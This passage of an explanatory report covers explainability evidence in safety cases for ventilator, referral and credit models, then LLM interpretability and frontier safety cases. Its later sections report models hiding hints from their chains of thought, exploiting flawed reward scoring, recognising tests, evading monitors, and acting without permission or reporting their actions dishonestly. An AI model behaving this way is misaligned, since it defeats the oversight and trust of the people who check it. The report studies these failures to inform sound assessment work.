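| Spontaneous respiratory rate | 0 | — | 24 | — |
| Sedation score | −1 | — | 0 | — |
| Features changed | | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Score for continued ventilation | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

The researchers conclude that at least five features have to change before the prediction changes, so for this patient the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one feature.

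The goal covers every patient, but this one was an easy case because a score of 0.93 is far from the threshold of 0.5. An ordinary error in one measurement might move a patient who scores 0.52 across the threshold. Jia and colleagues accept that one patient isn't enough, mark the goal as unfinished and suggest a robustness score based on the distance from each patient to the nearest counterfactual. Averaging these distances could hide the patients whose predictions are least robust. If 90 patients have a distance of 5 and ten have a distance of 0.1, the average is still 4.51. The team should report the shortest distances alongside the error rates, since a model that predicted continued ventilation for everyone would have no counterfactuals and would appear perfectly robust.

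The table also doesn't show that five changes are the minimum, because finding a set of five that works doesn't rule out a smaller one. All three versions include a completed breathing trial, a new ventilator mode and a lower pressure, so engineers could test whether these three changes are enough. A set of five changes has only 2⁵ − 2 = 30 smaller combinations, which a computer can test in moments.

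The table also contains evidence against the network. In versions 1 and 3, the network predicts that the patient is ready for extubation while still receiving 100% oxygen. Clinicians normally wait until a patient can manage on 50% or less. Either the search produced an implausible patient, or the network gives too little weight to oxygen level, which ranks second on average. The developers would have to find out which before using the ranking to support the claim about clinical factors.

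The study also proposes a hexagonal chart with axes for performance, data management, the human–machine interface, robustness, explainability and other safety controls. The area inside the plotted shape serves as a rough guide to safety, but it is unsuitable as a score because it depends on the order of the axes. For example, three scores of 1 and three of 0 give an area of 0.87 if the 1s are next to each other and zero if they alternate with the 0s.

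### Arguing that an explanation suits its purpose

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a reusable GSN argument for a claim that Jia and colleagues treat briefly, which is that the explanation is the right one to use. The top goal is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Developers fill in the model, the kind of interpretability they need and the context, then argue three things:

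- The method is right. It explains what the audience needs to know, and it is faithful enough to the model.
- The context is right. The explanation reaches the right audience, at the right time and in the right setting.
- The format is right, so that this audience can understand it and use it.

The answers depend on the purpose. A clinician may need an explanation with every diagnosis, whereas an automated car may need to produce one only after an incident. Ward and Habli also recommend developing the argument in phases alongside the model. Explanations first help find weaknesses in the data, then guide the model's design, then expose weaknesses in the trained model, and finally help users understand its decisions.

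Ward and Habli apply the pattern on paper to DeepMind's published system for diagnosing eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians also identify tissues before making a diagnosis, so they can follow the system's steps and check the map. Ward and Habli describe this form of transparency as faithful by definition, because the explanation is the system's own structure.

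That is true of the order of the steps, but neither network is interpretable. A clinician can see that the tissue map is correct without knowing why the second network recommends an urgent referral. The system resembles a concept bottleneck whose second stage is also opaque. An assessor should therefore credit it with providing a checkable intermediate result, but not an explanation of the diagnosis.

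The pattern concerns whether people can understand a model, not whether the model's reasons are acceptable, so it works best as one branch of a larger argument. In the ventilator case, it could replace the brief goal about the choice of method. The method would be a feature attribution that has passed faithfulness tests on this network, and the format would be a ranked chart with the matching checklist entries beside it. The audience would be the hospital's safety officer and intensive care clinicians, who would see the chart at a design review before release and after every update.

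### The NHS framework and other recent proposals

The National Health Service (NHS) in England already has two standards for managing the clinical risks of software: DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy their products. Both require a hazard log and a clinical safety case, but neither describes how to use explanations as evidence. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes a way to do so without creating new documents. Gigiu is a nurse and independent researcher, and the NHS has not issued the framework. It has five checkpoints:

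| Stage | Evidence from explanations | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Overall feature rankings and checks for bias | Hazard log |
| Validation and verification | Explanations of individual cases, and counterfactuals | Clinical risk management file |
| Clinical evaluation | Clinicians' review of whether they can use the explanations | Clinical evaluation report |
| Risk control | A summary that links the findings to safety claims | Clinical safety case |
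| After release | Monitoring for changes in the explanations | Surveillance plan and reports |

Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated warning system for sepsis. The SHAP values are high for age and white blood cell count but low for lactate and respiratory rate. The developers record the hazard that the system may miss patients with unusual symptoms, then add data and retrain until the SHAP values look more balanced. This is a good use of the hazard log, but balanced SHAP values don't show that the hazard is gone. A developer could adjust the data until the values look right while the model still misses the same patients. The log should also record how many patients with unusual symptoms the system missed before and after the change.

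*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study from the Alan Turing Institute, presents a harder problem. The institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which manages British en-route airspace, have trained a neural network to recommend changes of heading and altitude. It learned by trial and error in a simulator, where it received rewards for keeping aircraft apart, keeping them on their routes and avoiding needless instructions. The case study describes a hypothetical trial with live traffic in which a human controller approves every instruction. The agent is still in simulation, and the document is inconsistent about the agent's progress. It reports that the agent has qualified under an assessment adapted from controllers' training, but then raises the question of whether the agent should take that assessment.

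The case study suggests four strategies for a safety argument:

- Show how the balance of rewards shaped what the agent learned to prioritise.
- Show that explanations help controllers without adding too much to their workload.
- Map where the agent is competent before the trial, and monitor whether it stays within those limits.
- Show that people have clear authority to investigate problems and stop the trial.

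It suggests evidence for them, such as workload assessments and records of how often controllers override the agent, but leaves readers to work out the goals below each strategy. The fourth strategy matters most for explanation, because it would let an argument succeed even when individual explanations are imperfect. The case study also points out that a badly designed reward could make the agent consistently wrong in a rare but critical situation, and that this would be hard to detect from explanations alone. A ranking of inputs might show that the distance between aircraft affects the agent's decisions, without showing that the agent gives it too little weight.

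In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) list interpretability as one of seven families of evidence, alongside testing, expert judgement and formal proof. They consider it most useful for explaining why a failure happened or for showing that a system is incapable of something. They also reviewed 112 studies and found three recurring faults. Writers often claim that a system is no worse than another without showing that the other is safe or setting a numerical limit. They often fail to say how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is. No more than a tenth of the studies link claims to monitoring after release.

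In their own trial, on government tenders, the language model GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who normally score each bid. On 200 synthetic cases, the rate of inconsistency was 2.8% for a person paired with the model and 3.0% for two people, both below a 5% tolerance. The result shows consistency, but two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. It also provides little evidence about explanations, because the argument rests on comparing scores.

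None of these projects reports an authority approving a product on the strength of its argument:

| Proposal | How far it has been tried |
|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | A trained network and real hospital records, but no use on patients |
| Ward and Habli | On paper, using a published system |
| Gigiu | A simulated example |
| Air traffic control case study | An agent in simulation and an imagined trial |
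| Lee and colleagues | A pilot on 200 synthetic cases |

The wider field is in a similar position. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies, including the ventilator study, and found many designs and prototypes but few evaluations of long-term use in production.

### Should validation carry the weight instead?

Some critics think explanations deserve little weight even in a well-built argument. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that medicine often relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Medical theory has also supported treatments that later proved useless or harmful. London concludes that checking a model's accuracy and reliability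 for a defined task matters more than explaining how it works.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. A heat map can mark part of an X-ray without showing which feature there influenced the prediction, and clinicians are likely to assume it was the one they would have looked for. They recommend validating models thoroughly, both on the developer's own data and at other sites, and advise against requiring explainability for clinical use. They mainly criticise explanations of individual patients' predictions and accept that explanations can help developers and auditors examine a model as a whole, so their objection to using explanations during design is narrower than the title suggests.

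Explanations can reveal faults that validation misses, as with the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. The model would have passed validation at any hospital that gave asthmatic patients the same intensive care. A clinical trial could have exposed the fault, but only by putting patients at risk, whereas developers could see it in the additive model's curves before any trial.

Trial results carry over to other hospitals less reliably for a model than for a drug. A tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model's inputs depend on local equipment, treatment and record-keeping. Developers may also retrain the model every few months, which makes the results less reliable for the next version. Knowing which inputs a model depends on helps a team judge when the model needs a new trial.

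The critics are still right that explanations are limited evidence of safety. In the experiments with planted faults, heat maps often failed to reveal problems nobody suspected, and explanations have so far done little to improve people's decisions. Defenders of explanation concede much of this. Gigiu treats explanations as corroborating evidence, never as conclusive, and Jia and colleagues say they aren't enough to assure safety.

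A workable rule is that an explanation can justify delaying a release but never reducing the testing. If an attribution suggests that a ventilator model relies on the make of the machine, and changing that input confirms it, the developers should delay the model's release until they deal with the problem. If the attributions look sensible, the model still needs as many test cases as before. Under this rule, an air traffic agent that performs well could enter a supervised trial even though its developers can't fully explain it, provided that the tests cover the trial's conditions and people can stop the agent. Experienced controllers would need to set the test limits independently of the agent's rewards, since a test based on the same mistaken priorities would miss the same danger.

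### What an assessor should check

Safety cases tend to collect evidence in favour of a decision that the developers have already made. To counter this, the developers can write down every serious reason to doubt a claim, which safety engineers call a defeater, together with the evidence that would answer it. For the ventilator network, the list could start like this:

| Claim | Doubt | Evidence that would answer it |
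|---|---|---|
| The network performs well | Most of its "ready" predictions may be premature | Error rates at the threshold in use |
| Training reflects the requirement | The network may fail on patients like those it never saw | Results for failed extubations kept for testing |
| The network relies on valid clinical factors | It may be reading clinicians' decisions from the ventilator settings | Accuracy before clinicians change the settings |
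| The network relies on valid clinical factors | The ranking may depend on an impossible reference patient | The same ranking with several real patients as references |
| The network is robust | Patients near the threshold may change sides | The share whose prediction changes within measurement error |

The safety case should list each doubt as answered, accepted or open, and an assessor should be suspicious if it lists none. If the developers accept a doubt without fully answering it, the safety case should say who accepted it and why.

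Someone outside the development team should then review the argument. The team chose the explanation method, its settings and the cases to display, so a reviewer who sees only the finished charts can't tell what the team left out. The reviewer needs access to the model to recompute some of the explanations and alter inputs the team didn't choose. Lee and colleagues suggest giving this work to a government body or an accredited third party, which would check that the evidence is authentic and complete and that safety controls keep working over time.

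Explanations also go out of date. Jia and colleagues say that developers should regenerate them whenever they update a model. Gigiu recommends storing each one under version control, linked to a hash of the model or data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. For each update, Lee and colleagues propose a new top claim that the system remains acceptably safe afterwards. Developers support this claim by showing that they followed a controlled update process, that safety test results are no worse than before, and that performance in use stays within agreed limits.

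Some teams also monitor attributions between updates. Nirujan and colleagues describe a phishing detection system that checks for shifts in both SHAP values and the data, and reports a shift within 18 seconds. A shift in SHAP values can also come from a change in the population while the model stays the same. In the credit example used earlier, the lack of savings received 3.65 points when 90% of the population had no savings. If that share falls to 50%, the lack of savings receives 18.25 points for the same applicant and model. To separate the two causes, the team should keep the old reference cases and run the new model on them. Any difference from the old attributions then comes from the model.

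An assessor can put all this into eight questions:

1. Which claim does each explanation support, and would the argument still stand without it?
2. Does the top requirement contain a number that the system could fail to meet?
3. Which claims are unfinished, and who decided that the release could go ahead without them?
4. What doubts did the developers record, and what evidence answers each one?
5. Did the explanation pass tests of faithfulness on this model, with the settings in the file?
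6. Did anyone alter the inputs named in the claim and measure the effect?
7. Did an independent reviewer recompute the explanations and choose some of the cases?
8. Do the explanations come from the version awaiting release, and which changes will require new ones?

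## Explaining large language models to an assessor

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks a token and adds it to the text. Suppose a hospital wants an LLM to read referral letters from family doctors, mark each one urgent or routine, and write a short note for the specialist. An assessor wants to know what in a letter determines the mark and whether those reasons are medically sound.

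### Why the earlier methods fit poorly

A referral letter of 800 words has about 1,000 tokens, and an attribution method has to remove or replace them to measure their effect on the model's output. Deleting "no" from "no history of asthma" reverses the meaning, so the attribution to "asthma" depends on whether "no" was present when the software deleted "asthma". Engineers can remove whole statements instead, but they have to decide where one statement ends and the next begins.

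An attribution also needs a number to explain. For free text, the obvious candidate is the probability of the whole answer:

ln P(*y* | *x*) = Σ ln P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *x* is the letter and *y*ₜ is the answer's token number *t*. This measures the exact wording. If the model would recommend an urgent appointment in a hundred equally likely phrasings, each has a probability of 1%, although the recommendation is certain. Developers can avoid the problem by making the model fill in a field with "urgent" or "routine" and explaining only that field, which leaves the note to the specialist unexplained.

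The same LLM may also draft discharge letters and answer questions about billing. An explanation of how it sorts referrals does not cover those uses, and new instructions can change its behaviour as much as retraining would. The assessor therefore has to examine one model version together with its instructions, settings and any documents it can look up.

With an LLM, developers can also look for reasons in the text the model writes about its own reasoning or in the numbers inside the network.

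### How often the chain of thought omits a reason

Many LLMs write a chain of thought before they answer. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this text is part of the computation, because each new token depends on the tokens before it. But each token also depends directly on the prompt, so something in the prompt can affect the answer without appearing in the chain of thought.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to the models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. The hint might be a professor's opinion or an answer key left in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint, and they counted how often it did.

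Some of those switches would have happened anyway, because an LLM can give different answers to the same question. The researchers estimated the share that the hint caused as

1 − *q*/((*n* − 2)*p*)

where *n* is the number of options, *p* is the share of answers that switched to the hinted option, and *q* is the share that switched to any other. With four options, *p* = 30% and *q* = 4%, the hint caused about 93% of the switches.

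Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The rates were 20% and 29% when using the hint would have been improper, for instance because someone had obtained the answer without authorisation. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so an assessor should not take length as evidence that an explanation is complete. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with flawed scoring. The models exploited the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six sets of tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

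Both models date from early 2025. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran similar tests on newer models from several developers and found large differences between them. It also counted mentions in the chain of thought and in the final answer separately. In three models the gap was almost total:

| Model | Chain of thought mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
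| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

An assessor should ask for the full chain of thought. The answers alone, or a tidy rationale written for users, would omit nearly everything the chain of thought contains about the hint.

A low rate of disclosure matters less when someone reads many cases. Suppose the patient's surname improperly decides the mark in 40 letters. If each chain of thought has a 25% chance of mentioning the surname, the chance that none of the 40 mentions it is 0.75⁴⁰, or about 1 in 100,000. If each has only a 2% chance, the figure is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. The calculation assumes that omissions are independent, which is doubtful if the model has learned to leave the surname out of its stated reasoning.

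### Whether an omitted hint makes the reasoning false

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues against judging a chain of thought by whether it mentions the hint. A model may mention a hint while checking an answer it has already reached, even though the hint did not affect that answer. A hint may also affect the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned, for example by prompting the model to consider option C first and find good arguments for it. Those written arguments would then have produced the answer. The paper's experiments used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

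*Thought Branches* (2025) traces a hint's influence on a model's answer by cutting off the chain of thought at different points, letting the model finish it many times from each point, and counting how often it reaches the hinted answer. If the count jumps after one sentence, that sentence accounts for most of the shift toward that answer. The researchers found that the hint's influence was subtle, built up over the course of the reasoning, and persisted even after they removed the hint.

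The chain of thought can therefore still describe part of the computation, but that doesn't help much to justify the decision. If an applicant's surname leads a credit model to search more thoroughly for weaknesses, every weakness it lists may be real and may have contributed to the refusal, but the lender would still have treated the applicant differently because of the surname.

Developers can also make the chain of thought less informative by how they train the model. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write reasoning for the grader. OpenAI therefore suggests that automated graders should not see the chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The network's design also matters. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped Transformers, which run some of the same layers several times and so can do more computation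 before writing each token. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about setting a precedent that could lead to models whose reasoning nobody can read. An assessor who plans to rely on chains of thought should ask the supplier about both the training and the network design.

### Feature dictionaries

At each layer, an LLM represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. A single number rarely has one meaning, because the network represents more concepts than the list has numbers. A sparse feature dictionary is meant to break each activation into a few meaningful parts.

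Researchers usually build one with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on a huge collection of the LLM's activations. It approximates an activation *x* as

*x̂* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

where *d*ᵢ is a direction representing feature *i*, *f*ᵢ is that feature's strength, which can't be negative, and *c* is a constant. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises strong features, which pushes most of them to zero.

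Take an activation of only two numbers, (2.2, 1.6), and a dictionary with three directions: *d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and *d*₃ = (0, 1). With *c* = 0, two combinations reproduce it exactly:

1 × *d*₁ + 2 × *d*₂ = (2.2, 1.6), with total strength 3

2.2 × *d*₁ + 1.6 × *d*₃ = (2.2, 1.6), with total strength 3.8

The penalty favours the first. The "right" description therefore depends partly on what else is in the dictionary, and a larger dictionary may give a different one.

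The directions come without names. Researchers read the passages in which a feature is strongest and give it a label, which is a hypothesis. To test it, they change the feature inside the LLM and watch the output. Setting feature *i* to a new strength *s* changes the activation to

*x*′ = *x* + (*s* − *f*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ

and leaves everything else in it alone, including whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed it at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

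For the referral model, engineers might find a feature that responds to mentions of alcohol dependence. They would set it to zero on several hundred letters, change randomly chosen features by the same amount as a control, and compare how many marks change in each case.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) also describes features that seem to track a general property but fail to activate on some examples because a more specific feature activates instead. A feature labelled "smoker" might not activate on "twenty a day since school". An inactive "smoker" feature therefore doesn't show that the model overlooked smoking in a letter.

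### Attribution graphs

A dictionary lists the features that are active, whereas an attribution graph shows how they affect one another and the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in these steps:

1. They trained a set of features to reproduce the results of part of the network's computation, and put it in place of that part.
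2. They ran one prompt and added an error term wherever the replacement differed from the original, so that the output was the same.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one, by multiplying its strength by the weight of the link between them.
4. They removed minor links, grouped similar features and labelled the groups.
5. They suppressed or replaced groups of features in the original model to check that the output changed as the graph predicted.

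One prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. The graph ran from her symptoms and pregnancy to features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named, and from there to visual disturbances, which are one of its signs. Suppressing the pre-eclampsia features made the model suggest decreased appetite instead, which fits a disorder of the bile system. A clinician could judge whether this reasoning is sound, and the intervention is evidence that the model used it.

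The researchers also used a graph to check the model's explanation of how it did a sum. To add 36 and 59, the network used one path to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. It had learned to do sums separately from learning to describe them. An assessor should give even less weight to a rationale written after the answer than to a chain of thought, since the answer can't have depended on the rationale.

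### How much of the computation remains unexplained

Researchers can measure what a dictionary misses by running the LLM on the dictionary's reconstruction of an activation instead of the activation itself. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this for GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features. The model's performance fell to that of one trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the dictionary had left out information that was important to performance.

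Attribution graphs have similar gaps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), which describes the method, reports that the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original model only about half the time. Error terms make up the difference, but nobody can interpret them. If a feature receives 3.2 from "Dallas", 1.1 from "state" and 0.7 from error terms, 14% of its input is unexplained. The graphs also don't explain why the network attends to particular earlier words, which may be the most interesting part.

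Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their employer, Anthropic, said that a person could need several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours each, 300 referral letters would take 900 hours, and the letters are much longer than those prompts.

### Reading words from inside the network

A method from July 2026 is much quicker to use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they measure how a tiny change in the activation *h* there affects the final layer at the same or a later token, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

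*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(layer ℓ)

To read a new activation, they multiply it by *J*ℓ and apply the model's usual last step, which converts the final layer into a score for each token:

scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ℓ*h*))

Here *W* is the model's own matrix for scoring tokens, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts separates a general tendency to write a word from the effects of one context.

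The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the model wrote anything. When they swapped the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials.

They then split a fuller representation of each concept into two parts. The part that could be built from a few lens directions held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the other part. The lens therefore seems to find a small part of the activation that has a large influence on what the model can report.

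The same paper gives a good reason not to treat a word's absence from the lens as evidence that the model isn't using the concept. When the model only had to continue a passage in the past tense, it did so correctly, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when the researchers asked when the events took place, although the model used the tense in both tasks. Similarly, a referral model could use a patient's sex without "female" ever appearing.

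Anthropic reports that when its researchers blocked this part of the activations, Claude could still converse fluently and recall simple facts, but lost its more complex reasoning. The lens might therefore miss a bias that works like a simple habit. The basic lens also covers only single-token words, which excludes many medical terms, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise.

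Anyone can try the method on a model with public weights, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on such a model. A hospital that rents access to a closed model would have to ask the supplier to run the method.

### Internal evidence in release decisions

Anthropic used evidence from inside the model to assess Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. The system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's capabilities and risks, reports that the model often recognised behavioural tests as tests, so good behaviour in them might not carry over to real use. Researchers found internal representations related to fake or suspicious situations, which had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed these representations, the model behaved worse in some tests. Jack Lindsey, who worked on the audit, said that to his knowledge it was the first of its kind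 on a leading model.

The audit showed that some of the good results depended on the model recognising the test, which Anthropic's other tests could not show. The audit didn't stop the release. Gurnee and colleagues later found "fake" and "fictional" with their lens in similar situations, and removing them could also bring out bad behaviour.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how researchers used a feature dictionary to examine a fault seen during training. The model sometimes worked out that the answer to a problem was 24 but then wrote 48, because the training data wrongly marked 48 as correct. Features associated with panic and frustration were active during these episodes. The error was plain from the text alone, so the feature analysis added detail to a fault that people had already found. The episodes also show that a model's final answer can contradict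 its written reasoning.

OpenAI's published evidence for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, comes from the model's behaviour and chains of thought. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. However, OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes avoid detection under adversarial testing. It concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. An assessor therefore can't apply evidence about how informative one version's reasoning is to the next version.

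OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was less honest with users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Developers can observe both behaviours without examining the network's internals. In the cases that developers have made public, internal evidence has helped them interpret test results, but the clearest decision to withhold a model was based on the tests.

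### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable models, have begun to borrow the safety case from older industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sets out the arguments they could make. A developer of a weaker system can argue that it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, using capability tests as evidence. If the system could cause one, the developer has to argue that safeguards would contain it or that the system would not use its capabilities that way.

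Evidence from inside the network could matter most for claims about what a model would do. In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers couldn't rule out that it would deliberately do badly on capability tests or undermine monitoring. One sketch relied on interpretability, which here means the study of a network's internal workings. The sketch was meant to identify what researchers would need to show, and no real model has met its conditions.

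OpenAI went further after the security incidents of summer 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, and ask developers to track whether a model recognises tests, set thresholds that block further work, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. The record-keeping resembles EASA's requirement for accident data. As The Indian Express points out, the guidelines apply to training and not to deployment, so a hospital could not use them to judge whether a model suits its referrals.

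By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. Two days earlier it had signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
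- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The last claim depends directly on explanation, and the two before it are weaker without explanation because a test can reveal only what someone is able to detect. Goodfire, another of the assessors, will examine model internals. These assessments are at an early stage, and thezvi objects that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised.

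Specialists in conventional safety cases are also dissatisfied with frontier safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue for rethinking their foundations, using deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, as a case study. Habli also helped write the ventilator study and the interpretability pattern. Conventional safety engineers start from a particular use and its hazards, but a frontier model has no single use. A developer can therefore argue in general terms that a model won't cause a catastrophe without showing that it is safe to use in any particular hospital.

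### Amodei's case for a release test and Nanda's doubts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to routinely examine a model's internals when deciding whether to release it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he compares this to a brain scan. Developers would check the model for tendencies to deceive or seek power and for weaknesses that users could exploit, correct the problems through training, and check it again. His target is that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also mentions mortgage lending, where the law requires explanations that developers of opaque models can't yet supply.

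His main argument is that test results alone can't show whether a model behaves well because its aims are good or because it recognises the test, but that looking inside the model might. Some evidence supports him. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score LLMs, and asked four teams to find the fault. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team without them failed. Because the successful teams had both, the result doesn't show how much the internals contributed. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" inside a model trained to have a similar fault, and "secretly" and "trick" inside one disposed to write malicious code.

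Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that such a scan can be made reliable enough. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that the methods leave errors nobody can interpret, and that finding no sign of deception is very different from showing there is none. He thinks testing a model's behaviour also has serious limits. He would use interpretability as one of several layers of defence, and does not think any single method deserves high confidence.

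His team had recently reported that a simple classifier trained directly on the activations detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than one that used dictionary features. The simple classifier works much like the concept tests for image networks, so it is better suited to checking for a known fault than to finding an unknown one.

Amodei and Nanda disagree mostly about how reliable the scan could become, and the available tests can't settle that. If a method finds the planted fault in 19 of 20 models, the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that it finds at least 78% of such faults. These would also be faults that researchers knew how to plant, and an accidental fault may look different inside the network. Amodei's deadline has not passed, but on the published evidence Nanda's position is safer for an assessor to adopt. Like other explanations, a scan can justify delaying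 a release but not reducing testing.

### What an assessor in medicine or credit could accept

An assessor of a referral or credit model has an easier task than someone searching for deception, because the forbidden factors are mostly known, the use is narrow, and anyone can change the input. The most convincing design today keeps the LLM out of the decision itself. A lender could use an LLM to extract income, debts and missed payments from an applicant's documents, then use an additive scorecard to make the decision from those figures. The reasons for a refusal then come from the scorecard, as Regulation B expects, and staff can check each figure against the documents. The LLM still needs testing, because it might read the same bank statement differently if the surname changes.

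If the LLM does make the decision, the developer should fix the model version and instructions, limit the output to a few options, and test it on altered inputs. The test needs a baseline because an LLM can answer the same letter differently on two runs. Suppose the hospital takes 1,000 letters in which the patient's sex has no medical relevance and changes only the sex. The mark changes in 45 of them. When the hospital runs the original letters twice, the mark differs in 30. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 3.2 if the two sets of changes are independent, so it could be due to chance.

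The direction of the changes is more revealing. Suppose that the woman received the less urgent mark in 33 of the 45 letters, and the man did in 12. If sex made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 400 tests. The hospital would then have found a bias that the total number of changes does not show, without reading a chain of thought.

Other evidence can support these tests:

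| Evidence | What an assessor could accept it for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that the model quotes from the letter | Checking that the stated facts are in the letter | Whether those facts determined the mark |
| Full chain of thought | Finding suspicious reasons to test | Reasons that it omits |
| Rationale written after the answer | Very little, beyond its factual accuracy | What the model used |
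| Internal feature, confirmed by changing it | Showing that a named factor affects the output | Other factors and untested letters |
| Internal scan that finds nothing | Almost nothing alone | Anything that the method can't read |

Gigiu's proposals for NHS safety cases include links from each output to its source text and summaries of the model's chain of thought. The links are more useful than the summaries because software can confirm that a quoted passage exists and a clinician can judge whether it supports the statement. Engineers can then delete the passage and see whether the output changes. A chain of thought mentions what influenced the output only some of the time, and a summary can omit it even then, so the file should also contain the full chain of thought. Gigiu also suggests recording instruction templates and tracking, after release, how often the model invents or omits facts.

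The supplier can invalidate all of this evidence by updating the model. A hospital that rents an LLM should therefore have a contract that requires notice of any change to the model, keep the test letters, and run them again before it accepts the new version. American banks have less guidance on this because the 2026 guidance on model risk doesn't cover generative AI, so a bank and its validators have to agree on the tests themselves.
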